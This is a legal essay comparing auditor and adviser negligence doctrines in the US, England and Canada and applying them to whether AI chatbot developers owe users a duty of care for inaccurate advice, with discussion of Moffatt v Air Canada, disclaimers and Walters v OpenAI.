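The investors in *Bily* had put money into Osborne Computer, maker of the first mass-market portable computer. By autumn 1982 its sales were $10 million a month. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts showing a $69,000 profit for the year. The investors' expert put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million and listed over 40 failings in the audit. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning the board about weak accounting controls, but his superiors did not warn it. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983.

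The trial judge told jurors that the auditors owed a duty to anyone who reasonably and foreseeably relied on the accounts. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The Supreme Court of California set the award aside, limited ordinary negligence claims to the auditor's client, and adopted section 552 for outsiders who sue for negligent misrepresentation.

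Its first concern was that liability would be out of proportion to fault. The client writes the accounts, controls the records and decides who sees the report. The auditor gives a professional opinion based on hundreds of standards, many open to interpretation. Once the client fails, the auditor is often the only party left with money, and investors may blame it for losses that had other causes. Osborne's investors had hoped for a quick profit from a fast-growing company, and the court doubted that a less favourable audit report would have stopped them from investing.

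That doubt is about causation, which a jury could consider in each case. But the court expected a foreseeability rule to produce many expensive and weak lawsuits, and it did not trust juries to filter them out.

The judges also thought that investors and lenders could protect themselves, either in the ways Ultramares could have or by asking the client's auditor to report to them directly. This argument is persuasive for a venture capital fund, but it depends on the claimant having money, expertise and bargaining power. The court contrasted these investors with the "presumptively powerless consumer" in a product case.

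The courts' remaining disagreement was about incentives. New Jersey's judges had predicted that liability would make audits more careful. California's judges pointed out that nobody had produced data to support this, and thought it at least as likely that auditors would charge more or avoid young companies, which often fail. But they relied on legal scholarship rather than data, so neither court had strong evidence. The best argument they cited was that liability encourages care only if careful auditors lose fewer cases than careless ones. If investors sue after every collapse and juries cannot tell good audits from bad, an auditor gains little by working harder.

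### Assumption of responsibility in England

English judges took up this question in a case about a bank reference. The advertising agency Hedley Byrne was about to book space for a client, Easipower, and would be liable for the bill. It asked its own bank to find out whether Easipower was financially sound. Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, replied free of charge that they considered the company good for its ordinary business. They headed the letter "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

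The agency lost *Hedley Byrne v Heller* because of that heading. But in its 1963 decision, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, agreed that a careless statement could create a duty without a contract or a fee. Lord Reid explained that somebody who knows that another person is trusting his skill can stay silent, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he has accepted some responsibility for taking care. Lord Devlin looked for a relationship "equivalent to contract", one that would have been a contract if the listener had paid.

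Courts judge this assumption of responsibility by what the speaker said and did, so a private intention not to be responsible makes no difference. Critics therefore find the word "assumption" misleading. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), Lord Griffiths said that the phrase made sense only as a description of when the law will treat a speaker as responsible. A surveyor had valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer relied on the valuation without paying for a survey, and the chimney later fell through the roof. Although the lender had hired the surveyor, he owed the buyer a duty because he knew that most buyers of such houses relied on the lender's valuation. Ordinary house buyers have done better in English courts than most commercial claimants.

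### The purpose of the statement

Less than a year later, the House of Lords gave a much narrower answer in a case brought by a company that had relied on an audit. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over. Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000, and it sued the auditors, Touche Ross.

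In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the judges decided that the purpose of the legally required audit was to serve the company and its shareholders as a group, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The Canadian court took the same view in *Livent*. Caparo already owned some shares when it bought most of the others, but this did not help its claim because it had used the accounts to decide whether to buy more.

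Lord Oliver said that a duty would normally arise under three conditions. First, the adviser knows, or can infer, the purpose for which somebody needs the advice. Second, the adviser knows that the advice will reach that person, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, and that the person will probably act on it for that purpose without checking elsewhere. Third, the person does so and suffers a loss. These conditions are close to those in section 552, and neither set requires the adviser to know the person's name.

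*Caparo* is also famous for a general formula under which a duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship and a result that is fair, just and reasonable. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court said judges should first look for settled decisions and develop the law from those, rather than apply the formula afresh in every case.

The House of Lords and the New Jersey court both knew that investors read audited accounts. The New Jersey court treated this common practice as a reason to impose a duty, whereas the House of Lords treated it as a side effect of a document with another purpose. The English approach gives auditors more certainty, but it requires courts to identify one official purpose for a document that people use in several ways. This is easier when an adviser writes a report for one client and one deal.

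### Who asked, and was it sensible to rely?

Two decisions from 2018 show how little room the UK Supreme Court leaves for commercial claimants who stayed hidden or failed to check.

*Steel v NRAM* was a Scottish appeal about a solicitor's email. Jane Steel acted for a company that was selling one of several business units. Its lender had agreed to give up its security over that unit in return for repayment of part of the loan. The day before the sale, Steel wrongly told the lender by email that the company was repaying the whole loan, and attached documents releasing the security over every unit. The lender signed them the next day without checking its own file, which contained the true terms. When the company later failed, the lender had lost security worth about £370,000.

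The court held that Steel owed the lender no duty. She represented the other side, and a commercial lender acts unreasonably if it releases its security without checking the terms of its own agreement. She also could not have been expected to foresee that the lender would do this. Under this approach, reasonable reliance helps to decide whether a duty exists, so a claimant who should have checked may recover nothing, whereas a finding of shared fault would only reduce the damages.

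In *Playboy Club v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro*, a London casino wanted to know whether a gambler could cover his cheques. To hide why it was asking, it had an associated company called Burlington request a bank reference. The Italian bank replied that the man was trustworthy up to £1.6 million in any one week, although he had no account there when it signed the reference. The casino accepted his cheques, which proved worthless, and lost about £800,000.

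The bank won even though it had been extraordinarily careless. It owed a duty to Burlington, which had lost nothing, but not to the casino, because it had no reason to think that Burlington was asking for anybody else. Lord Sumption said that a speaker owes a duty only if it takes on responsibility to an identifiable person or group, although it need not know exactly who they are. The casino argued that it should have the same rights as a hidden principal, meaning someone who makes a contract through an agent without the other party knowing, but the court refused to extend those rights from contract to negligence. The result is not harsh, because the casino chose to conceal itself and the bank might have refused to answer if it had known about the gambling.

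### Which losses the duty covers

A claimant who passes one of these tests may still fail to recover a particular loss. Lord Hoffmann explained why in 1996 with the example of a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor examines it carelessly and declares it fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition that he would otherwise have cancelled, and suffers an injury that is an ordinary risk of climbing and unrelated to his knee. Although accurate advice would have kept the mountaineer at home, the doctor is not liable, because the mountaineer had asked only about his knee.

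Courts call this limit the scope of duty. The UK Supreme Court reconsidered it in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), which it decided alongside *Khan v Meadows*, the haemophilia case. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales asked the same six questions in both cases:

1. Does negligence law allow claims for this kind of harm?
2. Which risks did the defendant have a duty to guard against?
3. Did the defendant fail to take reasonable care?
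4. Did that failure in fact cause the loss?
5. Is the loss sufficiently connected to the risks identified in question 2?
6. Is there another reason to refuse damages, such as a loss that is too remote, has a different effective cause or was one the claimant should have avoided?

The mountaineer's claim fails at question 5. Courts can check this by asking whether the mountaineer would still have been injured if the advice had been correct and the knee had been sound. If so, the injury probably lies outside the doctor's duty. The majority treated this only as a check and gave priority to the purpose of the advice. Lord Leggatt reached the same result but put more weight on causation, asking whether what the adviser got wrong had caused the loss.

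The building society had bought interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected its mortgage business against rate changes. Grant Thornton wrongly advised that it could use an accounting method that would limit the effect of changes in the swaps' value on its accounts. When the error emerged in 2013, the corrected accounts showed that the society had too little capital, and it closed the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million. Lower courts treated this as a market loss, which was the society's own risk. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the society had sought the advice to find out whether it could hold the swaps without running short of capital. The society recovered only half its loss because it had also been careless.

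### Canada and the purpose of the undertaking

Canadian judges consider purpose earlier, when deciding whether the parties were close enough for a duty to arise. After *Livent*, a court first identifies what the defendant undertook to do and for what purpose, then asks whether the claimant reasonably relied on the undertaking for that purpose. The claim based on Deloitte's approval of documents for selling debt failed at this stage, but the claim based on its audit did not. Torys' *Five years on from Deloitte and Touche v Livent* (2022) emphasises that the case concerned losses suffered by an auditor's own client, so it did not settle what outsiders could claim.

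The Supreme Court of Canada applied similar reasoning to outsiders in a 2020 case about contaminated meat. Maple Leaf Foods had recalled meat products after a listeria outbreak, and sandwich shops that depended on its supplies lost sales. The shops argued that the company had undertaken to provide safe meat, but the court rejected their claim for lost business by five votes to four. It held that any such undertaking was meant to keep customers from falling ill, not to protect the shops' profits. The narrow vote suggests that judges who agree that purpose matters can still disagree about what the purpose was.

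### One valuation under every test

Suppose the owner of a warehouse hires a valuer and explains that she needs a report to borrow $1.5 million. She is talking to Harbour Bank but may try other banks. The valuer meets Harbour's loan officer several times to discuss the loan and sends the bank a copy of the report. The report contains no disclaimer and values the warehouse at $2 million, though a careful valuer would have said $1.6 million.

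The table omits the owner because she has a contract with the valuer. Each row is a separate version of the story in which a different person, or the same bank in a different deal, relies on the report and loses money. Everyone except the neighbour receives the report from the owner or the valuer and reasonably relies on it.

| Who relies on the report | Near-privity (New York) | Sections 552 and 5 | Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Assumption of responsibility (*Hedley Byrne*) | Purpose of the statement (*Caparo*) | Purpose of the undertaking (Canada) |
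|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Bank makes the $1.5 million loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another bank makes the same loan after Harbour declines | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Harbour lends a further $1 million a year later | No | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| An investor buys half of the owner's business | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
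| A neighbour gets a copy from a bank employee and uses it to price another building | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The second bank's claim fails in New York because the valuer never dealt with it, but the bank made exactly the kind of loan the valuer had in mind. Harbour's later loan is a harder case because it resembles the original one, which matters under section 552, but adds $1 million to a risk the valuer had accepted on different terms. Only the foreseeability test, which New Jersey has abandoned, would help the investor.

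Even Harbour might not recover its full loss on the original loan. Suppose property prices collapse, the owner stops paying, and Harbour sells the warehouse for $700,000. Ignoring interest and costs, it has lost $800,000. An English court would normally limit the damages to $400,000, the difference between the valuer's figure and the correct one, because Harbour had asked what the warehouse was worth that day and the later fall in prices was a risk of lending.

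## When the person harmed is the model's own user

The decorator in the tax case is not an outsider, and neither was the warehouse owner, who had a contract with her valuer. The decorator asked the question herself, acted on the answer, and probably accepted terms of use that form a contract with the developer. Courts wrote most of their tests to decide which outsiders may sue, so a user easily passes large parts of them.

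The decorator's situation fits section 552 because the developer supplies information in the course of its business, she wants it for hers, and she loses money in the dealings she asked about. (Someone with a question about personal income tax might fail this test, because the section covers guidance in business.) New Jersey's former foreseeability test is even easier to meet, since anyone who runs a chatbot can foresee that people will act on its answers about tax. A Canadian court would start with what the developer undertook to do, and the service exists to answer users' questions.

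The New York and English tests are harder to apply because they depend on what the speaker knew. The decorator stated her purpose and the reply went to her alone, which is a closer link than the phone call Security Pacific unsuccessfully relied on. But no employee of the developer read her question. She meets all three of New York's conditions if the contents of her message count as the developer's knowledge, and none otherwise. Lord Oliver's conditions in *Caparo* are easier for her to meet, because the adviser can infer the purpose of the advice and need only know that it will reach a member of an identifiable class.

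Her loss fits the purpose of her question, since she asked whether to charge sales tax and lost money because she didn't. If the answer had been true, she wouldn't have received a bill. The amount is more debatable. If she had added tax to her prices, some customers might have gone elsewhere or bargained her down, so the developer could argue that she would have lost part of the $9,000 anyway.

### A class of one

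Cardozo worried about auditors' liability to readers they could not count. The decorator's answer had one reader, who described her trade and said what she wanted to know. The bean weighers in *Glanzer* knew little more than that about their buyer. A chatbot, unlike a balance sheet, can also ask questions. If the answer depends on her turnover or where she works, the developer can train the model to find out before it replies. On this view, each user is a class of one, so Cardozo's concern about an indeterminate class does not apply.

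The argument depends on what the user types. Someone who asks only for the current sales tax threshold might be a decorator, a student or a journalist, and the answer is much like an entry in a reference book. If a user says she is a self-employed decorator and asks whether she must charge her customers sales tax, the reply is advice on a decision she is about to make. Many real conversations fall between these two, and a court would have to read the whole exchange to decide which kind they resemble more.

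Developers have a good answer to the class-of-one argument. The decorator's lawyer treats each conversation as a separate relationship, but the careless act was releasing an untested model to everyone. The developer can therefore fairly ask the court to consider the consequences across all users too.

A national chain of tax preparers could also mislead tens of thousands of clients through one careless decision, if its head office sent the wrong tax threshold to every branch. The total loss may be enormous, but few lawyers would doubt that the chain owes each client a duty of care. The chain charges every client and assigns each one a member of staff, whereas a developer may do neither. Those differences are relevant to whether the developer took responsibility for the decorator, but they don't make her any harder to identify.

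### What millions of answers could cost

Suppose a model gives 100 million advice answers in a year and 1% of them, or one million, are wrong. If users rely on 5% of those wrong answers and lose $200 each time, their 50,000 losses total $10 million, or ten cents for every advice answer. This is a rough estimate of what the developer might have to pay.

If the mistakes are unrelated to one another, the total varies little from year to year, falling within $90,000 of $10 million in about 95 years out of 100. It would still vary fairly little if some users lost much more than others. If one harmed user in a hundred lost $10,100 and the others lost $100, the average loss would still be $200, and the total would usually stay within about $450,000 of $10 million.

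But a model's mistakes are often related. Suppose instead that the 100 million answers divide evenly among 100 legal rules. Each rule has a 1% chance of being out of date in the model, and when it is, every answer about it is wrong. The average is still a million wrong answers and $10 million in losses a year. But in 37% of years there are no losses, in another 37% the loss is $10 million, and in about 8% it is $30 million or more.

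A shared error may also be about something for which people rely heavily on the model and lose a lot when it is wrong. In the second column below, a million people ask about a tax threshold that has changed, and all get the old figure. In the third column, their questions arrive evenly through the year and the developer corrects the error after a week.

| | Unrelated errors | One shared tax error, uncorrected for a year | The same error, corrected after a week |
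|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 100 million | 1 million | 19,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of wrong answers relied on | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Average loss | $200 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $400 million | $7.6 million |

The year-long error costs 40 times as much as all the unrelated errors combined, but it is still easier to define than the liability in *Ultramares*. The people affected are those who asked one particular question between the change in the law and the correction. The developer partly controls the length of that period because it can check its model whenever a threshold changes.

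Having to guess at reliance and losses is a more serious problem for the developer than the number of users. If reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, and the average loss anywhere from $50 to $2,000, the $10 million in the first column could be as low as $500,000 or as high as $500 million. The June survey of American adults narrows the range only a little, because it counted the people who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, not the answers they acted on.

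A court that refuses to recognise a duty because the losses are unknown discourages the claims that would show how large they are. By McHugh's standard, a developer's potential liability for advice on common subjects such as tax seems large rather than indeterminate. Liability is more plausibly indeterminate when a user puts a general model to a rare use that the developer had no reason to expect.

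Most of these losses would never become claims, since few people sue over $200. Lawsuits are more likely when a model gives thousands of users the same wrong answer, because they could combine their claims and prove the developer's carelessness once. Each user would still have to show that they had relied on the answer.

### Can a developer know what nobody there has read?

Negligence law usually assumes that a person who responds to someone knows something about them. In *Care for Chatbots*, an article on English and Canadian law, Peter Wills (2025) argues that language models break this assumption, because a company can now respond to the details of a stranger's problem when no one at the company knows those details. Wills proposes redefining "knowledge" so that a duty of care can arise when a model gives someone individualised advice.

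*Hedley Byrne* shows why the proposal is attractive. If the bankers in that case had replaced their staff with a program that read each credit enquiry and wrote the reply, the enquirer would have relied on the same letter and lost the same money. Yet if only human knowledge counts, the bank could have escaped its duty by automating the job.

A respectable counterargument is that knowing about the claimant also lets a speaker decide whether to accept responsibility, and on what terms. Lord Reid's speaker knows that somebody is trusting him, so he can stay silent or refuse responsibility. An auditor who hears about a $10 million investment can raise the fee. Nobody at the developer makes any such choice about the decorator.

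The company can, however, decide in advance how its model will handle questions like hers. The model could look up the current threshold, ask for her turnover or decline to answer. The company cannot so easily charge more when more money is at stake, because users generally pay a flat fee or nothing. Wills's proposal is therefore easier to defend as a reason to require precautions than as a reason to make the developer liable for losses of any size.

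A rule that treats the developer as knowing what the user told the model would need a limit. If a user uploads a 200-page contract and asks about one clause, it would be harsh to treat the developer as knowing everything on the other pages. A court could count only what the user presented as relevant to the question.

Wills also asks whether the designer, the user, or both control a model when it produces a statement. He would have courts give more weight to who understands how the system works than to whose hardware it runs on. That seems right in the tax case, where the developer may rent its computers from a cloud company that had no part in deciding how the model would answer tax questions. Even developers cannot fully explain why a model gave one answer instead of another, so the test can only compare how well each party understands the model. The developer understands it far better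 than the decorator does.

A further difficulty arises when a developer's carelessness makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose the developer never tested its tax answers, but the threshold changed an hour before the decorator asked, and a careful accountant would also have given her the old figure. Wills points out that courts could say that the developer was careless but did not cause the loss, or that it was not careless at all. Her claim fails either way, but the choice matters more for businesses that use models in their own work, because the first approach could make the mere use of a model a breach.

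### The airline's chatbot

Wong found only one decided case on a chatbot's careless statement, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's bereavement policy, which said that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

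Moffatt bought a ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. A staff member had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the two had discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

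Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880 in the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

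Rivers based the duty of care on the parties' relationship as service provider and consumer, and dealt with it in one sentence. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website more trustworthy than another or to check one against the other. The airline referred to contract terms that might have protected it but did not produce them. It had to pay $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two slips in addition, and its own figures come to $670.88 in damages.)

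Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, describes the tribunal's ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about companies' pre-programmed tools. The step may have been even smaller, because the chatbot may simply have selected replies that somebody at the airline had written. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

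The subject of the advice matters more for AI developers. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund policy, on which customers would treat it as the authority. The developer of the decorator's model does not set sales tax, so the model's answer is a claim about the world rather than about the company. Moffatt was also buying from the airline, and the advice concerned the price.

We can learn little about carelessness from the case either. Rivers heard no evidence about how the chatbot was designed or tested. A developer with millions of similar conversations at stake would bring lawyers, expert witnesses and its terms of use. Moffatt did not sue whoever had supplied the chatbot, so Rivers never considered a supplier's duty. The decision would not bind a court even on the points it did settle, because it came from a small claims tribunal.

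Its most useful reasoning for the decorator is that a company cannot distance itself from a chatbot it chose to offer to the public. That applies at least as well to a developer that runs its chatbot under its own name.

### Whose statement is it?

The fullest English treatment of the question is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement on harm caused by AI. The Taskforce is an industry-led body that explains how existing law is likely to apply to new technology. Six drafters prepared the statement in consultation with experts including Wills. It does not bind any court, but it may carry weight because English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to *AI liability clarified?*, a report on legaltechnology.com.

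An AI model is not a legal person, so a claimant must find a person or company to hold responsible for its words. A claim for negligent misstatement requires that the defendant made or adopted the statement, or that somebody made it on the defendant's behalf. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer of a model or an application as making a statement to the chatbot's users. It expects courts to look instead at the company that uses the chatbot, for example to serve its customers.

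That company is likely to be responsible if it presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a business website, where visitors may assume that the business has authorised everything, including a chatbot. English law could reach the same result as *Moffatt* this way. The law firm Freshfields adds that liability is more likely when a company adopts a chatbot's output or publishes it without adequate oversight. For example, an accountant who copies the wrong threshold into a letter to a client has adopted the chatbot's output.

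According to Slaughter and May, a company that merely passes on what it presents as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about the content, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. This is the developer's best defence in the tax case, especially if the chatbot's page carries a warning. But the comparison with passing on information is imperfect. An estate agent who repeats a seller's description of a house can point to the seller, who made the claim and may be liable for it. The decorator's answer came from the developer's own model, so if the developer is not responsible for it, nobody is.

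The Taskforce's view that developers don't make statements to users is most persuasive when users reach the model through another business. In the tax case, the developer runs the chatbot itself, so users see the developer's name. A court could hold that the developer presents the answers as its own, or that users understand them to be a machine's output and not the company's opinion. The Taskforce's reasoning supports either result, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* confirms that no English court has settled how a model's statements are attributed to a company.

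A&O Shearman notes that a provider may make implied claims about a tool's development, testing or accuracy even if it labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. The decorator could argue that by offering to answer tax questions, the company implied that it had done some testing on tax. She would then be suing over the company's own claim, but she would have to show that she had relied on that claim as well as on the answer.

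The Taskforce's approach to carelessness is more helpful to users. It would have courts examine not the false output itself but the decisions that allowed it, such as those about design, testing and deployment. This suits the tax case well, because no person composed the answer and reasonable testing would have caught the error. It also weakens the argument for insisting on attribution. If the wrong is releasing an untested tool, it is not obvious why the decorator's claim should depend on whose "statement" the tool produced. Wills treats making a representation and providing a service as alternatives, and providing a service describes a consumer chatbot more naturally.

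A user's claim would still depend on what the developer knew. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, the Taskforce's January draft said that a developer would generally need to know that somebody was likely to act on the information for a known purpose. A developer who made a general model and didn't know about a specific use would be much less exposed to liability than the maker of a specialised product. But the draft also accepted that a developer might be liable to a group, such as the visitors to a website, without knowing about a particular visitor or exactly what the chatbot had told them. This position is close to Wills's proposal but doesn't require redefining anything.

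Under the final statement, developers of general models are unlikely to owe a duty where harm results from "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses", in A&O Shearman's words. Excluding insufficiently tested uses makes sense if another business has put the model to a new use without testing it. But if the exclusion also covered the developer's own failure to test, a developer could avoid a duty of care by neglecting to test. Tax advice is also a foreseeable use, since the Rutgers University study found that people often asked about their own taxes, benefits and legal affairs.

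English courts have yet to test any of this. Charlie Morgan wrote in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (September 2026) that their judgments about AI had mostly dealt with its effect on litigation itself, such as invented material in court documents, and that claims over harm caused by AI would take time to arrive. The New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (May 2026) still used the Air Canada case as its example.

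### What the developer offered to do

Wong reaches a more favourable answer for users by starting from what the provider offered. He thinks the UK Supreme Court's decisions in *Grant Thornton* and *Khan* point towards a duty when a company markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant". Of the six questions in those cases, he expects the second, about the risks the defendant had to guard against, to cause the most difficulty. The answer would depend heavily on what the provider had said the chatbot could do.

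Neither case fully supports that argument. Accountants plainly owe a duty to their clients, and doctors to their patients, so the judges were deciding how far an accepted duty extended. Whether a chatbot's provider owes a duty at all is closer to the question in *Hedley Byrne*. Wong's approach is still useful there, because advertising is evidence of the responsibility a company has taken on. A developer that invites people to bring it their tax questions would struggle to claim that it never meant anyone to rely on the answers.

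Wong expects courts to decide the scope of the duty by considering all the relevant claims about a service in light of its purpose. He thinks it would be too narrow to look only at the contract and fixed on-screen warnings, since a person who gives detailed legal advice for a fee could not reduce her duty to nothing with a general disclaimer. He also thinks it would be too broad to count everything the chatbot says about itself, which would make a provider responsible for legal advice as soon as the model gave any, because users can manipulate a model into saying almost anything.

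Marketing is an unreliable guide to a developer's duty when it differs from how people use the product. The decorator may never have seen an advertisement, and two companies with equally capable models could owe different duties because one advertised more cautiously. A court could reduce this problem by also considering how the company knows people use the product. A developer that describes its chatbot as a writing aid should not benefit much from that description if its own records contain millions of tax questions from users.

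Another question is how good the assistant has to be. Wong suggests that the phrase "intelligent assistant" promises something comparable to a human secretary. The decorator could not expect a secretary to know the sales tax threshold from memory, but a careful one, asked whether to charge the tax, would look up the current rule or suggest asking an accountant. Even by that modest standard, a developer whose chatbot could search the web would have to explain why it gave her a flat no based on an outdated figure.

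## Disclaimers and reasonable reliance

The developer's lawyers would probably reply that the company had warned her. OpenAI, for example, displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A decorator who sees a similar line whenever she types a question cannot say she thought the chatbot was infallible. But a warning can affect her claim in three ways, and it may work in one way but not in another.

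A disclaimer can prevent an assumption of responsibility, so that no duty of care arises, as the heading on the bankers' letter did in *Hedley Byrne*. It can also make reliance unreasonable, because a sensible person would have checked the advice. Or it can exclude or limit a liability that would otherwise exist, as small print in a contract is usually meant to do.

ChatGPT's notice is poorly worded for refusing responsibility. An accountant who hung a sign in her office admitting that she can make mistakes would still owe her clients a duty of care. The notice's advice to check is more useful to the developer, because it supports an argument that it was unreasonable for the decorator to rely on the answer. Neither the admission of mistakes nor the advice to check mentions liability, so a developer that wants to exclude it needs to do so elsewhere, normally in its terms of use.

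### The surveyor's red letters

The surveyors who missed the unsupported chimney had a much stronger disclaimer. According to Estates Gazette's full report of the judgment, *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, the buyer had signed a form accepting that the surveyors took no responsibility to her, and the valuation repeated the disclaimer in red letters. Her claim would have failed if only the common law had applied.

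Her claim survived because of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which stops a business from using a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable.

In an appeal heard alongside hers, a council argued that the Act did not apply to its disclaimer because the disclaimer had stopped a duty from arising, so there was no liability to exclude. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords did not. Lord Griffiths asked whether a duty would have existed "but for" the notice. If so, the business has to show that relying on the notice is reasonable. Without this rule, any business could avoid the Act by writing "we accept no responsibility" instead of "we are not liable".

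Lord Griffiths named four factors that a judge should always consider when deciding what is reasonable. The table shows how they apply to the house buyer and the decorator.

| Question | The house buyer | The decorator |
|---|---|---|
| Could she bargain over the disclaimer? | No | No |
| Could she easily have got the advice elsewhere? | Only by paying for a second inspection | Yes, from the tax authority's website, free and in minutes |
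| How difficult was the task? | Elementary for a competent surveyor | Easy for one threshold, harder across every subject users ask about |
| Who could better bear the loss? | The surveyors, who could insure | The developer, unless the same error reached very many users |

The buyer won because the answers all favoured her. The decorator's case is closer, mainly because she could have checked so easily. She may also have paid nothing, whereas the house buyer had paid the lender a £36.89 fee that covered the valuation. Lord Griffiths added that excluding liability might be reasonable where "breathtaking sums" depended on advice and the adviser could not buy enough insurance. A developer could cite that remark if one outdated threshold exposed it to hundreds of millions of dollars in claims. The remark would be less persuasive as a reason to pay nothing, since he also suggested limiting liability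 to the amount of the insurance.

The buyer's lender, Abbey National, had proposed another solution, which was to let buyers choose between a valuation without liability and a report with it. The report required no more work from the valuer but cost £100 extra on a £20,000 house, and few people chose it. An AI developer could make a fairer offer by giving free answers at the user's own risk and selling a service for which it accepted liability up to a stated limit.

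The 1977 Act still covers the decorator if English law governs her claim, because she asked the question for her business. Since 2015, the Consumer Rights Act has covered terms and notices aimed at consumers, such as the man in the symptom case. It requires them to be fair and keeps the ban on excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The United States has no equivalent national statute, so the effect of a developer's terms there depends more on state law.

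Singapore also applies the reasonableness test. In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two lawyers argue that a standard disclaimer of responsibility for AI errors is unlikely to pass it. They cite a case in which a Singapore court penalised a lawyer for filing fake citations from an AI tool and called the failure to check them negligent. But that lawyer was the tool's user, so if trusting a chatbot without checking is careless, the case helps developers at least as much as their customers. Courts do, however, expect more checking from lawyers than from people in trades such as decorating.

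A notice that describes the service is different from one that only denies liability for it. The House of Lords quoted an earlier judgment that described mortgage valuations as taking about half an hour in the house, without lifting fitted carpets. Buyers bear the risk of defects that such an inspection would not reveal, unless something visible should have made the surveyor suspicious. Similarly, a developer could warn that its model's tax information ends on a particular date. A user who then relied on the model for a later tax year would have a weak claim, whereas the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not describe any such limit.

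### Warnings and advertising

Google warned users that Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, "may display inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views." The wording also suggests that the answers are not Google's own statements, which could matter to a court deciding whom to hold responsible for them.

Lawyers now recommend similar wording to businesses that use chatbots. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) advises them to make clear that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be wrong and that its views are not those of the business. It also warns that a business may be liable if it states or implies that the output is accurate.

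Developers' advertising can come close to implying that users can reasonably rely on a model's advice. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it promoted the model's results on bar exams and other tests. It now invites American users to connect their medical records. The law professor Eugene Volokh notes in *Large Libel Models* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that a company could probably avoid liability for defamation by describing its chatbot's output as fiction. But that would be bad for business, so companies "tout their general reliability" and admit only that errors are possible.

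A developer can honestly sell a product as good but imperfect. An exam score measures average performance, so publishing one doesn't promise a correct answer to the decorator's question. The invitation to connect medical records is harder to reconcile with a general warning, because people have little reason to share their records unless they expect to use the answers. A developer that asks for personal details to give more useful advice has encouraged reliance, and one line about mistakes does little to discourage it.

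### A reader who did not believe the answer

The best-known American decision on AI disclaimers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case from Georgia. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

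Walters sued, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a defamatory statement in Georgia must be one people could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts". In its order, quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, the court concluded that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the summary without trying to verify it. The judge relied on both the repeated warnings and what Riehl already knew.

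Walters also lost because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently and admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that the company knew would sometimes invent facts. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for any error, however hard it had worked to prevent it. That answer would not defeat the decorator's claim, which identifies specific tests that would have caught an outdated threshold.

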